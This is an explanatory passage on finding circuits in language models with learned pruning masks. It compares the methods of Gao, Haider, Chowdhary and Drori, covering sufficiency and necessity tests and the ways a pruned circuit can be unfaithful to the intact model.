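Researchers who use pruning to explain a behaviour usually learn the mask instead of ranking components. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

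Their components, called nodes, are very small: single neurons, single channels inside an attention head, and single entries that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each node has an adjustable parameter. If the parameter is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise the node's activation stays fixed at its average over the training data. Training adjusts only these parameters, not the model's weights. As with Voita and colleagues' learned gates, it minimises the task loss plus a penalty for every node kept. Unlike those gates, the masks are not random, and the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve in place of the jump between keeping and removing a node. A search then finds the number of nodes at which the loss is 0.15, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 0.86. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections.

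At every target loss, learned masks found much smaller circuits than keeping the nodes with the highest gradient scores. This is an advantage of searching over sets of nodes. If two nodes do the same job, a ranking gives them similar scores and tends to keep or delete both, while a learned mask can keep just one.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, learn masks for whole blocks, attention heads and single neurons at the same time. They chose a different stand-in because they were concerned that with zero or mean ablation, the search might assemble a new solution instead of finding the one the model uses. The model processes a clean prompt, such as "The war started in 1950 and ended in 19", and a corrupted one that starts in 1901. A node with mask m then outputs

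m · (clean activation) + (1 − m) · (corrupted activation)

Closing a mask therefore replaces useful information with misleading information. Training rewards masks that keep the predictions close to the intact model's, rank the correct answer above the wrong one, and leave few nodes open. If the mask for a block or head is closed, so are the masks for all the neurons inside it.

In GPT-2 small, the circuit for comparing years kept nine of the 144 heads and gave the right kind of answer 99.2% of the time. The circuit for identifying indirect objects kept 34 heads and half of the feed-forward blocks, and was 95.8% accurate. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method removed 91% of the heads for the indirect-object task.

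As always with patching, the 135 patched heads outside the year-comparison circuit still do whatever they do for both prompts, so deleting them would probably ruin the model. Gao and colleagues show what patching can miss with a task in which the model must remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching leaves out the part of the circuit that copies the name to the end of the text, while mean ablation includes it.

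### Testing sufficiency and necessity

A circuit is sufficient if the model still performs the task when everything outside the circuit is ablated. It is necessary if the model fails when only the circuit is ablated. Passing the sufficiency test is weak evidence for a learned mask, because training selected the mask to pass it. Gao and colleagues therefore also ran the necessity test, and found that ablating the few nodes in their circuits severely damaged task performance.

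Passing both tests does not mean that each component in the circuit is necessary. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, use a definition that allows for this. They look for a set of heads in Gemma-9B such that the model performs poorly when the whole set is removed, but recovers enough of its performance when any ten of those heads are restored. If such a set contains 40 heads, removing one leaves 39, so single-head ablation could give all 40 a score near zero.

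The evidence that Gemma contains sets like this is limited. "Enough" means only a quarter of the lost performance. Chowdhary and colleagues measure performance by how well a simple classifier separates correct from incorrect statements using the model's final activations, not by the model's own answers. The search also tries only ten random subsets at each step, although a set of 40 heads has about 848 million subsets of ten.

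### Why a sufficient circuit can omit critical components

Conversely, and more surprisingly, a circuit can be sufficient without containing the components that do the most damage when ablated. Every sufficient circuit would have to contain a component if the model could never perform the task without it, whatever else was present. But single-component ablation shows only that the intact model performs worse without the component, which may not hold once other components have been pruned.

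The two kinds of score can disagree when components offset each other. Heads D and E in the earlier example each look critical when ablated alone, but a sufficient circuit can omit both because their effects cancel.

Layer normalisation, which contributes to self-repair after a single ablation, can also make up for many missing nodes at once. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 towards the correct answer, and the residual stream has a size of 20. After normalisation, their combined contribution is 10/20, or 0.5. If pruning removes nine of these nodes and enough of everything else to shrink the stream to 2, the remaining node contributes 1/2, also 0.5. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found evidence of this when replicating Gao and colleagues' work. Pruning shrank the residual stream, and circuits had to be much larger when Drori held the normalisation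 factors at their original values.

A component may also repeat information that others could supply. In one of Gao and colleagues' models, two successive attention layers wrote nearly proportional values to the same entry of the residual stream. Zeroing the second layer's contribution raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.004, while replacing it with a rescaled copy of the first layer's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007. The researchers therefore left the second layer out of their circuit for counting brackets and scaled up the first. Ablation correctly shows that the intact model depends on the second layer's contribution, but that contribution mostly amplifies information the first layer has already written.

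Haider and colleagues' circuit for identifying indirect objects seems to be a case of the same mismatch. It has no attention heads in layer 8 (counting from 0), where the circuit Wang and colleagues built by hand in 2022 has two of its four inhibition heads. The pruned model still names the right person 95.8% of the time, so it must rely on the other two or avoid the repeated name some other way.

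Drori tested the mismatch by ablating each node separately and checking whether the pruned circuit included the 20 nodes whose ablation did the most damage. Every circuit did poorly. Under both zero and mean ablation, many of the missing nodes were active on most inputs and had no obvious meaning. Drori suspects that they act like a constant, keeping activations in the range that later layers normally receive. If so, they are critical to the intact model but do little to explain why it gives one answer rather than another, so a low overlap with single-node ablation is not necessarily a fault in the circuit.

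### Circuits that the intact model does not use

In the same replication, Drori found a more serious problem by training masks on a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". The model had no reason to have learned this, but a circuit of about 30 nodes did it with more than 95% accuracy. The corresponding real task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about ten nodes. Masking selected nodes can apparently create a behaviour, so a small and accurate circuit doesn't prove that the intact model works that way.

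The random seed mattered too. In another task, the model read about two people and had to choose the pronoun for the first. The prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't fit the second person. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both people had the same gender, whereas the intact model gave it 81% on average. Haider and colleagues found that five seeds selected much the same heads in Llama-3.2-1B. Their misleading stand-ins may make shortcuts harder to find, but the models and tasks also differ.

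Drori used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits, but thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. The results are therefore stronger evidence against choosing the smallest circuit than against Gao and colleagues' particular circuits.

A reply to Drori's post proposes ablating random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead of all of them at once. In the example with D and E, removing each with probability one half would remove exactly one of them half the time, which would expose the cancellation. A stricter version lets an adversary choose the subset, but the adversary must choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs. Otherwise, the adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual inputs.
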